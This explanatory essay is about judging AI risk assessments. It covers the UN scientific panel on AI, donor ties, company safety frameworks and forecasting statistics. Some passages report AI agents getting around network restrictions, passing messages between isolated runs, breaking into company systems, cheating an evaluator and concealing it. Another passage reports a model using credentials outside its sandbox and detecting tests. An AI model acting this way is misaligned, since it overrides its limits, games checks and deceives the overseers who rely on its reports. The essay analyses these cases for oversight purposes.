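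How much four company employees matter depends on how the panel makes decisions. Four votes out of 40 would rarely change a majority decision, but if every member has to agree, any one of the four could block a sentence. Oweke reports that the resolution creating the panel set no rules of procedure because governments could not agree on them, so the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs had to write them. Oweke used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have more say over the panel, but anyone can check whether the resolution sets any rules.

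Governments can't edit the panel's findings the way they edit IPCC summaries, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. But UN staff help write them. The preliminary report lists three people who helped with drafting and editing, and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The panel says the drafting staff answer to its members on content. According to Oweke, governments had wanted the UN to provide only administrative help, and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

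### Donors and declarations of interest

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for money and help in kind. The fund's wealth comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. The panel doesn't give amounts, conditions or dates. Spain co-led the negotiations that created the panel and offered to host its first in-person meeting, but readers can't tell whether it paid for one meeting or for half the budget.

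In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, published within a week of the report's release, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden made this a central complaint. They stress that the gaps are not evidence of capture, but they want the panel to publish the amounts and conditions of its funding. They also want governments to pay into a common pool so that no country's money supports a particular report.

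Members must declare their financial, professional and personal interests. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that the UN assessed these declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on remedies where necessary, such as having a member sit out a discussion. But the preliminary report contains no individual declarations. Tucker and colleagues point to the European Medicines Agency, which publishes its experts' forms in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps its forms confidential, so the panel's practice is common but not the best available.

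*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a tie is weaker than a salary from either company, and it is unclear which way it would bias members' assessments, since some early investors in Anthropic also pay for research into AI's dangers. If the UN accepts that conflicts exist, it could end much of the argument by publishing which members have them and what it did about each.

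The critics have interests too. Virginia Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. The Umeå group receives European Union grants and complains in its article that the panel neglects existing rules such as the EU's AI Act. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has taken money from the Omidyar Network. The critics and their publisher disclosed these interests at the end of the article.

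### How the panel handles disagreement

The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but its preliminary report presents "a broad consensus" and adds that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues object that this hides the disputes readers most need to see. They have a good point, although they misquote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members rejected at least one point.

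Panels reach broad consensus most easily on vague sentences. The panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Suppose 30 members put the chance of catastrophe at 2% and ten put it at 40%. All 40 could sign that sentence, and readers would not learn that a quarter of the panel gave an estimate 20 times as high as the rest. The panel could publish its members' estimates anonymously, which would show such a split without embarrassing anyone.

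The July press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is no more precise. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the panel, said science can't guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Like "we cannot rule out serious harm", that statement is consistent with any probability of harm. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said the risks to societies, security and "our species" were "too high". Whether a risk is too high depends on values as well as evidence, and the panel is supposed to avoid prescribing policy.

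Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the secretariat, said in the same release that the report's findings were "independently verified". The panel's account of how it worked doesn't support that claim. The members wrote the report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The account mentions no outside reviewers, whom the IPCC requires, and the panel has left wider consultation with external experts for later.

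### Whose evidence the panel uses

The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results those companies choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel relies on similar evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

They are partly right. The panel took its chart of test scores from Epoch AI, a research group outside the companies. One test in the chart is FrontierMath, on which the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. But OpenAI commissioned the original problems and had access to most of them. The panel also cites Anthropic's own account of a spying campaign that used its model. Neither fact makes the evidence wrong. The panel could help readers by stating next to each result who designed the test, who ran it and who could have kept the result private.

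Most of the report's eight main findings concern subjects other than catastrophic risk, including the concentration of AI in a few firms, neglected languages, misinformation and children's rights. This weakens the criticism that the panel emphasizes catastrophic risk because its most prominent members study it. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel has not explained how it chose and ranked its topics.

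### What the panel has published since

In September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its first brief on a single subject. The subject was an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The brief draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's independent investigation and wider research. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

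Three of the Umeå researchers criticised the brief too. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, the panel treats a company's negligence as a technical mystery and pays too little attention to legal liability. They also object to wording such as the statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward.

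The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), acknowledges the company's failings. It calls overlooked cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson", then describes a "more insidious and grave concern", that current training can produce agents which adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The panel and its critics therefore disagree mainly about emphasis. The critics have a stronger case against the word "willingly", because the panel could simply have described the agents' messages. But an agent that hides its actions is hard to supervise whether or not it has intentions.

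Choosing a dramatic case is a form of sample selection. One incident can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. The panel did at least label the brief an "advance unedited version" and promise to keep earlier versions online when it updates the text, which makes later changes easy to trace.

UNIN's later *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* covers a very different subject, the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI. It reports the panel's finding that a country can benefit without building the most advanced models itself. The choice of topic is evidence against the charge that the panel cares only about catastrophe. It could also be a sign of political influence, since China had urged the panel at the appointment vote to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Without a published method for choosing topics, outsiders can't tell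 which explanation is right.

### The International AI Safety Report and its shared chair

Bengio has also led the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after hosting an AI summit in November 2023. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
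| Who set it up | The UN General Assembly | The British government |
| Who chose Bengio | The panel's 40 members, who elected him and Ressa | The British government |
| Who writes | The members, with help from UN staff | Researchers whom the chair selects |
| Who comments on drafts | Nobody outside, according to the account in the preliminary report | An international expert panel that advises the chair |

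The *International AI Safety Report* has an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations, and the UK government's page for the report links to written principles for the panel. These give the report a clearer review procedure than the UN panel has had so far. But the report also gives more power to one person, the chair, who decided the scope and picked the writers. A reader who suspects bias should look at which advisers' comments the chair rejected and why.

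In April 2025, the British government also announced a £720,000 contract, without competition, for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with Bengio as the report's chair. Kahl accepts the practical argument that the chair needed staff who answered to him. The government prepared a conflict-of-interest assessment but has not published it.

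Bengio is also on the advisory board of the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's research fund. LawZero, a non-profit he founded to work on safer AI, won a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months from the project. When a member of the House of Lords asked about this in October 2026, the government replied that the board has no role in choosing which projects get money. It did not answer the part of the question about declared interests. Kahl criticises the institutions, each of which may have checked its own decision without considering how Bengio's roles fit together.

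None of this shows that the money shaped Bengio's views. He was warning publicly about AI in 2023, before LawZero existed. The overlap matters more when readers count sources. If the UN panel and the Safety Report both call a risk serious, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two bodies with different leaders. The panel and the report may also cite the same studies, and readers can compare the reference lists to check.

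### Government institutes with a new mandate

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes in 2023. In 2025, both countries renamed them and changed what the institutes would assess.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025) |
| Dropped or played down | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and "responsible AI" |
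| Added | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessments of foreign AI, including censorship and hidden access |
| Kept | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Government's reason | Protecting citizens from people who would misuse AI, and helping the economy grow | Supporting American innovation and ending what it called censorship and excessive regulation |

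The British institute's founding document had listed biased outputs among the harms it would study. When the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the new name, he said the institute's work would not change, but his department wrote in its press release that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. For someone interested in existential risk, the change was smaller than it looks, because the institute launched the Alignment Project five months after the announcement and still tests whether models behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

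In the United States, the institute's language changed before its name did. Wired reported in March 2025 that a revised agreement for the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and added a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security.

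The best way to spot a change like this is to list every kind of harm in an institute's last report under the old mandate, then check which are missing from the next one. Suppose an institute tests for eight harms and finds serious problems with four. A new minister tells it to drop three of the eight, including two of the four with problems. The institute then finds serious problems with two of the remaining five, so the share of tested harms with serious problems falls from 50% to 40% even though no model has improved.

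New subjects deserve the same attention as missing ones. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This result suited the US government, which wanted other countries to buy American AI. It may also be correct, and outside researchers can repeat the test because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

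CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. It tested American models on the same claims, which was fair. However, it had no matching set favoured by the American government, so the evaluation could detect Chinese political influence in a model but not American influence. The centre continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic on weaknesses in their models, so the new mandate did not stop it from examining American companies.

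Governments can have good reasons for narrowing an institute's mandate. A small institute may do better work on three dangers than on eight, and other regulators already deal with discrimination. An official who gives the second reason should be able to name the body that has taken over the dropped work.

### Safety frameworks with moving thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what protections they will add if a model has those abilities. The companies can rewrite these frameworks at any time, so a company that is about to break a promise can weaken it first and still comply with its current framework.

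In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities that its framework tracks. It said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules instead, such as limits on political campaigning. It also added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. The two companies sell similar products, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain why they moved in opposite directions.

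When a laboratory changes a safety standard, the timing is often more informative than the content. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered some employees with access to its models' core files. About a week later, it announced that it was applying that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticised Anthropic for weakening the standard at the last minute. The company may have had a sound technical reason, and it recorded the change in its version history, but the same change would have been much less suspicious a year earlier.

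Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when, according to Time, it dropped its promise not to train or release more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate protections in advance. The company argued that pausing alone would not make anyone safer if its competitors continued. That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it made the promise, so a useful check is to ask what the company has learned about its competitors since then.

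Some revisions tighten the rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) introduces written safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough) and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff. Readers can avoid seeing only the changes that fit a suspicion by listing every difference between two versions and marking each as stricter, looser or unclear before reading the company's explanation.

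### Low ratings and worried staff

In November 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. Help Net Security reports some of the evidence in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for testing software. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5, and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. The new model's rate is nearly 13 times lower than Mythos 5's but only slightly lower than Opus 5.5's.

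Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), found that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, so only about 40 of every 1,000 test runs would show how the model acts when it has not considered this. If it behaved well in all 40, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could still be as high as about 7%, at a 95% confidence level. A "low" rating based on such tests therefore deserves less confidence than 1,000 runs would normally justify.

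Other news that month seemed to contradict the rating. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

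The rating and the employees' doubts can both be right, because Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2, while the employees were worried about more powerful systems that the companies have not released. "Many" employees could mean 30 or 1,000, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter. To find out how many employees disagree with a published rating, a company could survey everyone who has seen the evidence, keep the answers anonymous, and print the results next to the rating.

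Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade but judges current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). These two views are consistent if he expects the danger to grow. For example, if the yearly risk doubled each year and added up to about 10% over ten years, the risk in the first year would be only about 0.01%.

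His estimate also exposes a gap in the companies' reports. Each report covers a company's current models, so nobody has to add up the risk from all future models. If a company released 20 models over a decade and each had an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the company could honestly call each one low-risk, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%.

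Doubts from the people who write a laboratory's reports bear more directly on those reports. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had resigned by early October 2026, calling the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's criticism of the culture doesn't show that any particular report was false. He would be well placed to identify any sentence that managers softened or test that they left out, and such a claim would be far easier to check. Readers can also compare reports OpenAI publishes after his departure with those he worked on to see whether tests have disappeared or warnings have become vaguer.

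### A summary checked against its full report

Most people read only the summary of a long report, so a change of emphasis there can matter more than an error in the full text. A small example is the short blog post that the Forecasting Research Institute published with the fifth wave of LEAP in February 2026. One question was about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Institute's own test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The post called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

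Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* compares the post with the matching passage in the full report, which contains caveats the post left out. The superforecasters' score on the test dates from 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions. Many of these concern weather, sport or financial data, where AI benefits from having more data rather than better judgment. AI systems also get many attempts. Superforecasters were among those who raised these objections most clearly, so some of the people the post called bullish expected AI to pass a test they considered flawed.

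To illustrate the objection about repeated attempts, suppose an AI system is slightly worse than the superforecasters but has a 2% chance of beating their score by luck in any one round. A new round starts every two weeks, or 26 times a year. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one lucky win in a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%.

The blog post's figures were accurate, and "bullish" was a fair description of the dates. The post also said that people debate the milestone's significance, a statement that Good Judgment quotes but gives the post little credit for. The omission still matters, because readers of the post would learn of the debate but not that superforecasters had helped start it.

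Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and companies, so it stands to lose business if customers decide that AI is just as good. This doesn't weaken its comparison of the two passages, which anyone can repeat, but it is a reason to check its other claims more closely. Good Judgment writes that superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the best AI on one type of question, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. If lower scores are better, the superforecasters' score was only 32% lower than the AI's, and "almost 50%" matches how much higher the AI's score was than theirs (about 48%). Good Judgment also quotes individual superforecasters without saying how many others agreed with them.

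The Institute also has an interest, because a milestone on ForecastBench sounds more important if people take the benchmark seriously. But it published the objections to its own benchmark in the full report, where Good Judgment found them.

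## Combine the checks into a judgment

The seven questions usually give mixed results. A panel's wording may be fair and its forecasting record good, while half its members share a funder. To reach a judgment, the reader still has to estimate how many independent opinions the panel contains, how much each source's interests should affect the weight of its statements, and whether the remaining doubt could change a decision.

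### How many opinions a panel contains

Averaging experts' estimates cancels much of the error when their mistakes are unrelated, because some guess too high and others too low. But averaging doesn't reduce an error they share, such as one that forty experts all take from the same flawed study. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

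That smaller number is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*),

where *n* is the number of experts and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. If *r* is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same error. Forty experts with *r* = 0.3 count as 40/12.7, or about three.

The formula comes from comparing variances. If each expert's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent experts has an error variance of *v*/*n*. A correlation of *r* between the experts' errors raises this to *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*, the same variance as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent experts. The variance never falls below *rv*, however many experts are added, so the effective sample size can't exceed 1/*r*.

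| Experts | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Four experts with *r* = 0.1 are worth as much as forty with *r* = 0.3. An organiser who already has ten similar experts therefore gains more from adding one who would make different mistakes than from adding thirty more like them.

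Ignoring correlation can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose each expert's warning, taken alone, would double the odds of danger. Treating forty warnings as independent would multiply the odds by 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If correlation makes the forty equivalent to 3.1 independent warnings, they multiply the odds by only about 9.

Since nobody can score forecasts of extinction, readers have to take a value of *r* from questions that have been settled. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for members of human crowds. Experts who read the same papers and attend the same conferences may well be at the top of that range or above it.

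Shared information seems to contribute more to shared errors than shared methods do. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) analysed data from a large forecasting project that randomly assigned training to participants. Forecasters with the same training were no more likely to be wrong together than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 15% more often than those on different teams. The training was a short course, so this is weak evidence about people who spend ten years in one field. Unlike the training, the teams may not have been randomly assigned.

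Even the most accurate tenth of those forecasters tended to be wrong on the same questions. Three people from that group were all wrong on 2.95% of questions. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 0.15%.

Unanimity can mislead for the same reason. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's 1965 work, to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human judges only 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have all been wrong together.

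Sources from one institution probably overlap even more. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that the errors of 21 AI judges correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If experts behave similarly, ten people from one laboratory provide fewer independent opinions than one person from each of ten laboratories.

### When 241 language models agree

An extreme example is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026), which asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the AI Impacts survey. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

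Kauk warns that the 241 AI systems' answers are not independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls. A headline saying that the systems confirmed the danger with unusual precision would therefore be misleading. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources are mentioned in 18% of the explanations, and may have influenced others that don't mention them. The 10% is also between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, as one might expect from a blend of published figures, though that could be a coincidence.

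The effective sample size is probably tiny. Spiro tested three leading models on 568 forecasting questions with known answers and found an average error correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, 241 models would count as about 1.3 independent ones. Those three models were older and the questions were different, but even a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 241 to about two. If the models are repeating the polls, a reader who has already counted the polls should give the models no extra weight.

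The typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest, which is harder to explain as simple repetition. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they may understand the danger better, or their developers may have trained them on different text or in a different way. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data, which would be far more informative than asking another 241 models.

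Models released since March 2026 also agreed more closely with each other, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points in their answers, compared with 5.5 for older models. If newer models share more of their training data, their closer agreement is a sign of greater dependence rather than greater certainty.

People can echo polls too. A professor who answers 5% because she remembers that figure from the survey adds no information to it. Panel organisers can reduce this by asking members to record an estimate before they see anyone else's, and to list the sources that influenced it most.

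### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is stronger evidence when the person giving it had a reason to stay silent. American courts apply a similar rule to confessions. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court explained that even people who are not especially honest tend not to incriminate themselves unless they believe what they are saying.

Suppose a company loses money whenever it issues a warning, so it warns 30% of the time when a danger is real and 3% of the time when it isn't. If you initially think the danger is 10% likely, your odds are 1 to 9. The company's warning multiplies those odds by 0.30/0.03, or 10, which raises the probability to about 53%. A campaign group that raises more money when people are alarmed might warn 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't. Its warning multiplies the same starting odds by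 only 1.5, which raises the probability to about 14%.

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates for AI companies or safety charities. If the campaign group, which nearly always warns, says nothing, the probability falls from 10% to about 3%. If the company says nothing, the probability falls only to about 7%, because the company is usually silent anyway. A reassuring statement from a group that usually warns therefore deserves extra weight, as does a warning from a company with something to lose.

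Many people already make this kind of adjustment. Knight and Chiang (2008), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that American newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates persuaded fewer readers when they matched the paper's known leanings. In the 2000 election, according to Brown University (2011), the New York Times' predictable endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers, while surprising endorsements by the Chicago Sun-Times and the Denver Post won over about 3%.

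The Williamson case also shows the limits of the rule. Police had caught Reginald Harris with 19 kilograms of cocaine. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Fredel Williamson. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Harris's admissions about himself were more credible because they harmed him, but that this did not make his claims about Williamson more credible. Blaming a more important criminal might have gotten him a shorter sentence.

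Readers can also judge each part of a company's warning separately. A laboratory's admission that its own agents broke out of a test environment deserves extra weight because it hurts the laboratory's reputation. If the laboratory adds that only companies with safeguards like its own should build such systems, that claim deserves no extra weight, since it would help the laboratory against competitors.

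Jacob Coxon had mixed interests when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation of the company. But he still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. A warning that damaged only Anthropic could raise the value of those shares, while one that damaged the whole industry would lower it. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he believes his warning, but weaker evidence that the warning is right. His statement that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors also deserves extra weight, because it weakens his own case.

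A company's interests can be harder to read than one person's. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for stock market listings within two weeks, as Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) read the companies' later warnings as a familiar attempt to shape regulation. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

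Alexander thinks warning people about its own product would be a very stupid way for a company to make money. He also notes that Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried. If alarm were good for business, LeCun would have a reason to express it too. But companies may differ in how much they expect to gain from regulation, so one counterexample doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

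A reader who can't tell whether a source would lose or gain by warning might give each possibility a 50% chance. The correct method is then to average the warning rates for the two kinds of source, which gives a 60% chance of a warning when the danger is real and 31.5% when it isn't. With these rates, a warning raises a 10% estimate to only about 17%. Averaging the two results above, 53% and 14%, would wrongly give about 34%. The correct answer is much closer to 14% because self-serving sources warn far more often, so there is a 92% chance that a given warning came from one.

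### An audit of an invented panel

Suppose a government has a 40-member panel that estimates each year how likely AI is to cause a $1 trillion disaster before 2050. The median estimate rises from 4% to 9%, and a minister announces that experts' concern has more than doubled. An adviser has to recommend a response.

Before opening the report, she lists the measures under discussion and works out how likely the disaster would have to be for each to be worth its cost. Incident reporting, for example, would cost $1 billion and remove 5% of the risk. If the disaster were certain, that reduction would save $50 billion on average, so incident reporting is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1/50, or 2%.

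| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk it removes | Worth its cost above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 5% | 2% |
| Independent testing before release | $6 billion | 10% | 6% |
| Two-year pause in training larger models | $100 billion | 50% | 20% |

She then works through the seven questions. All 40 members answered each year, and the wording was identical, so neither non-response nor framing explains the rise. But twelve members are new in the second year. The median of the 28 who stayed went from 4% to 5%, so changes of mind seem to explain only about one of the five percentage points.

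All twelve newcomers gave estimates of 20% or more, so the panel's median became the midpoint between the 20th- and 21st-lowest answers among the 28 members who stayed. Those answers were 8% and 10%, which puts the median at 9%, close to the view of a fairly worried long-standing member.

Nine of the twelve newcomers used to work for the same safety charity, and most of their written explanations rely on one of its reports. If the newcomers' errors have a correlation of 0.7, their twelve opinions count as about 1.4 independent ones. But four of the twelve have tested recent models for the government, which no other panel member has done, so they may know something the others don't. The panel did not record its members' politics.

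Eight newcomers and eight long-standing members had once answered the same 15 forecasting questions about AI accidents. On average, the newcomers' estimates were 6 percentage points too high and the long-standing members' were 1 point too high. This suggests that the newcomers lean towards alarm, but 15 questions are too few to establish it.

The report gives its sources and reasoning. An earlier draft said most of the rise came from new members, and the minister's office deleted that sentence. The deletion is a good reason to distrust the minister's announcement, but it didn't affect the members' estimates, so the adviser doesn't adjust the 9% for it.

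The adviser does adjust for possible bias in how the newcomers were chosen. She divides the odds instead of subtracting percentage points, because subtraction can push a small probability below zero. The panel's 9% is odds of 0.099, and the 5% from the members who stayed is odds of 0.053. The change in membership therefore raised the odds by a factor of about 1.9. She can't tell how much of this came from bias and how much from better knowledge, so she allows for anything from no bias to a bias that doubled the odds. Halving 0.099 gives 0.049, or a probability of 4.7%, so her range is 4.7% to 9%.

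Incident reporting is worthwhile throughout that range, and the pause is never worthwhile. Only the decision on independent testing depends on how much she trusts the newcomers, because testing becomes worthwhile at 6%. She can recommend incident reporting now and focus on testing.

Asking the twelve former members for their current estimates would be an inexpensive way to learn more. If their median is about 5%, the rise in the panel's estimate probably depends on who was appointed. If it is about 9%, events may have persuaded most experts except the 28 who happened to stay. The four newcomers who tested models could also show the others their results, and then everyone could give a new estimate. Or the government could look for a cheaper testing scheme. If one costing $4 billion removed as much risk, it would be worthwhile at any estimate above 4%, so the dispute about the newcomers would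 no longer matter.

The adviser should also check why the twelve former members left and how officials made earlier appointments. If officials had spent years removing worried members, last year's 4% was too low, and the newcomers may have corrected an old bias rather than introduced a new one. In that case, she should extend her range upwards as well.

Her range covers only the suspected tilt, but the panel could also be honestly wrong. Suppose a typical expert's odds are wrong by a factor of four in either direction. Averaging the odds from forty independent experts would reduce the typical error to a factor of about 1.25. If *r* is 0.3, the error would still be a factor of about 2.2, which is larger than the tilt she was worried about. An error of that size in either direction would give a range of roughly 4% to 18%. Her advice on incident reporting and the pause would stay the same across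 that range.

### Mistakes auditors make

People tend to audit the assessments they dislike. Suppose each of the seven checks has an independent 10% chance of flagging a sound assessment. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. An auditor who checks only assessments she dislikes could therefore discredit about half of the sound ones without learning that the assessments she agrees with fail just as often.

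The best guard is to write down the checks, and what would count as failing each, before seeing the result. The auditor should then apply the same list to an assessment that reached the opposite conclusion. Beaumaster and Schrater took a similar precaution in their own research by registering 73 predictions before the relevant tests, which made failures harder to forget. They reported that 48 held, three held in part, 21 failed and one went unscored.

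An auditor can estimate the most that each financial tie could plausibly shift an assessment, then check whether a shift of that size would change the decision. She should use the same rule for a company's money as for a charity's. Some auditors mistakenly treat any funding as disqualifying, but nearly everyone who works on AI full-time gets money from a company, a charity or a government. If 31 of the 40 panel members do, excluding them leaves nine people, who may be independent mainly because they work on something else.

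An auditor can also easily correct for the same bias more than once. In the invented panel, she might replace the 9% with the 5% from long-standing members because she distrusts the newcomers, then halve the odds because the newcomers lean towards alarm. That would give 2.6%, even though the 5% already excluded the newcomers' answers. She might also halve the odds once for the newcomers' shared employer, again for their shared beliefs and again for their forecasting record. This would turn 9% into 1.2%, too low to justify even incident reporting, even though all three could be signs of the same bias. To prevent this, she should write the cause next to each adjustment and allow only one adjustment per cause.

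Auditors have their own interests. A journalist gains more from exposing a biased panel than from reporting that it was sound, and an adviser may know which answer her minister wants. Auditors should therefore disclose their funding in as much detail as they expect from a panel. A colleague can also withhold the panel's estimates and the members' names until the auditor has finished the checks that don't require them.

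As a further safeguard, two people with opposite interests can set the maximum tilt separately. If one sets it at 1.5 and the other at 4, the low end of the range would be 6.2% for the first and 2.4% for the second. The first would recommend independent testing, which is worthwhile above 6%, while the second would still be undecided about it. Both would recommend incident reporting, and readers of their audits could see that they disagree only about the maximum tilt.
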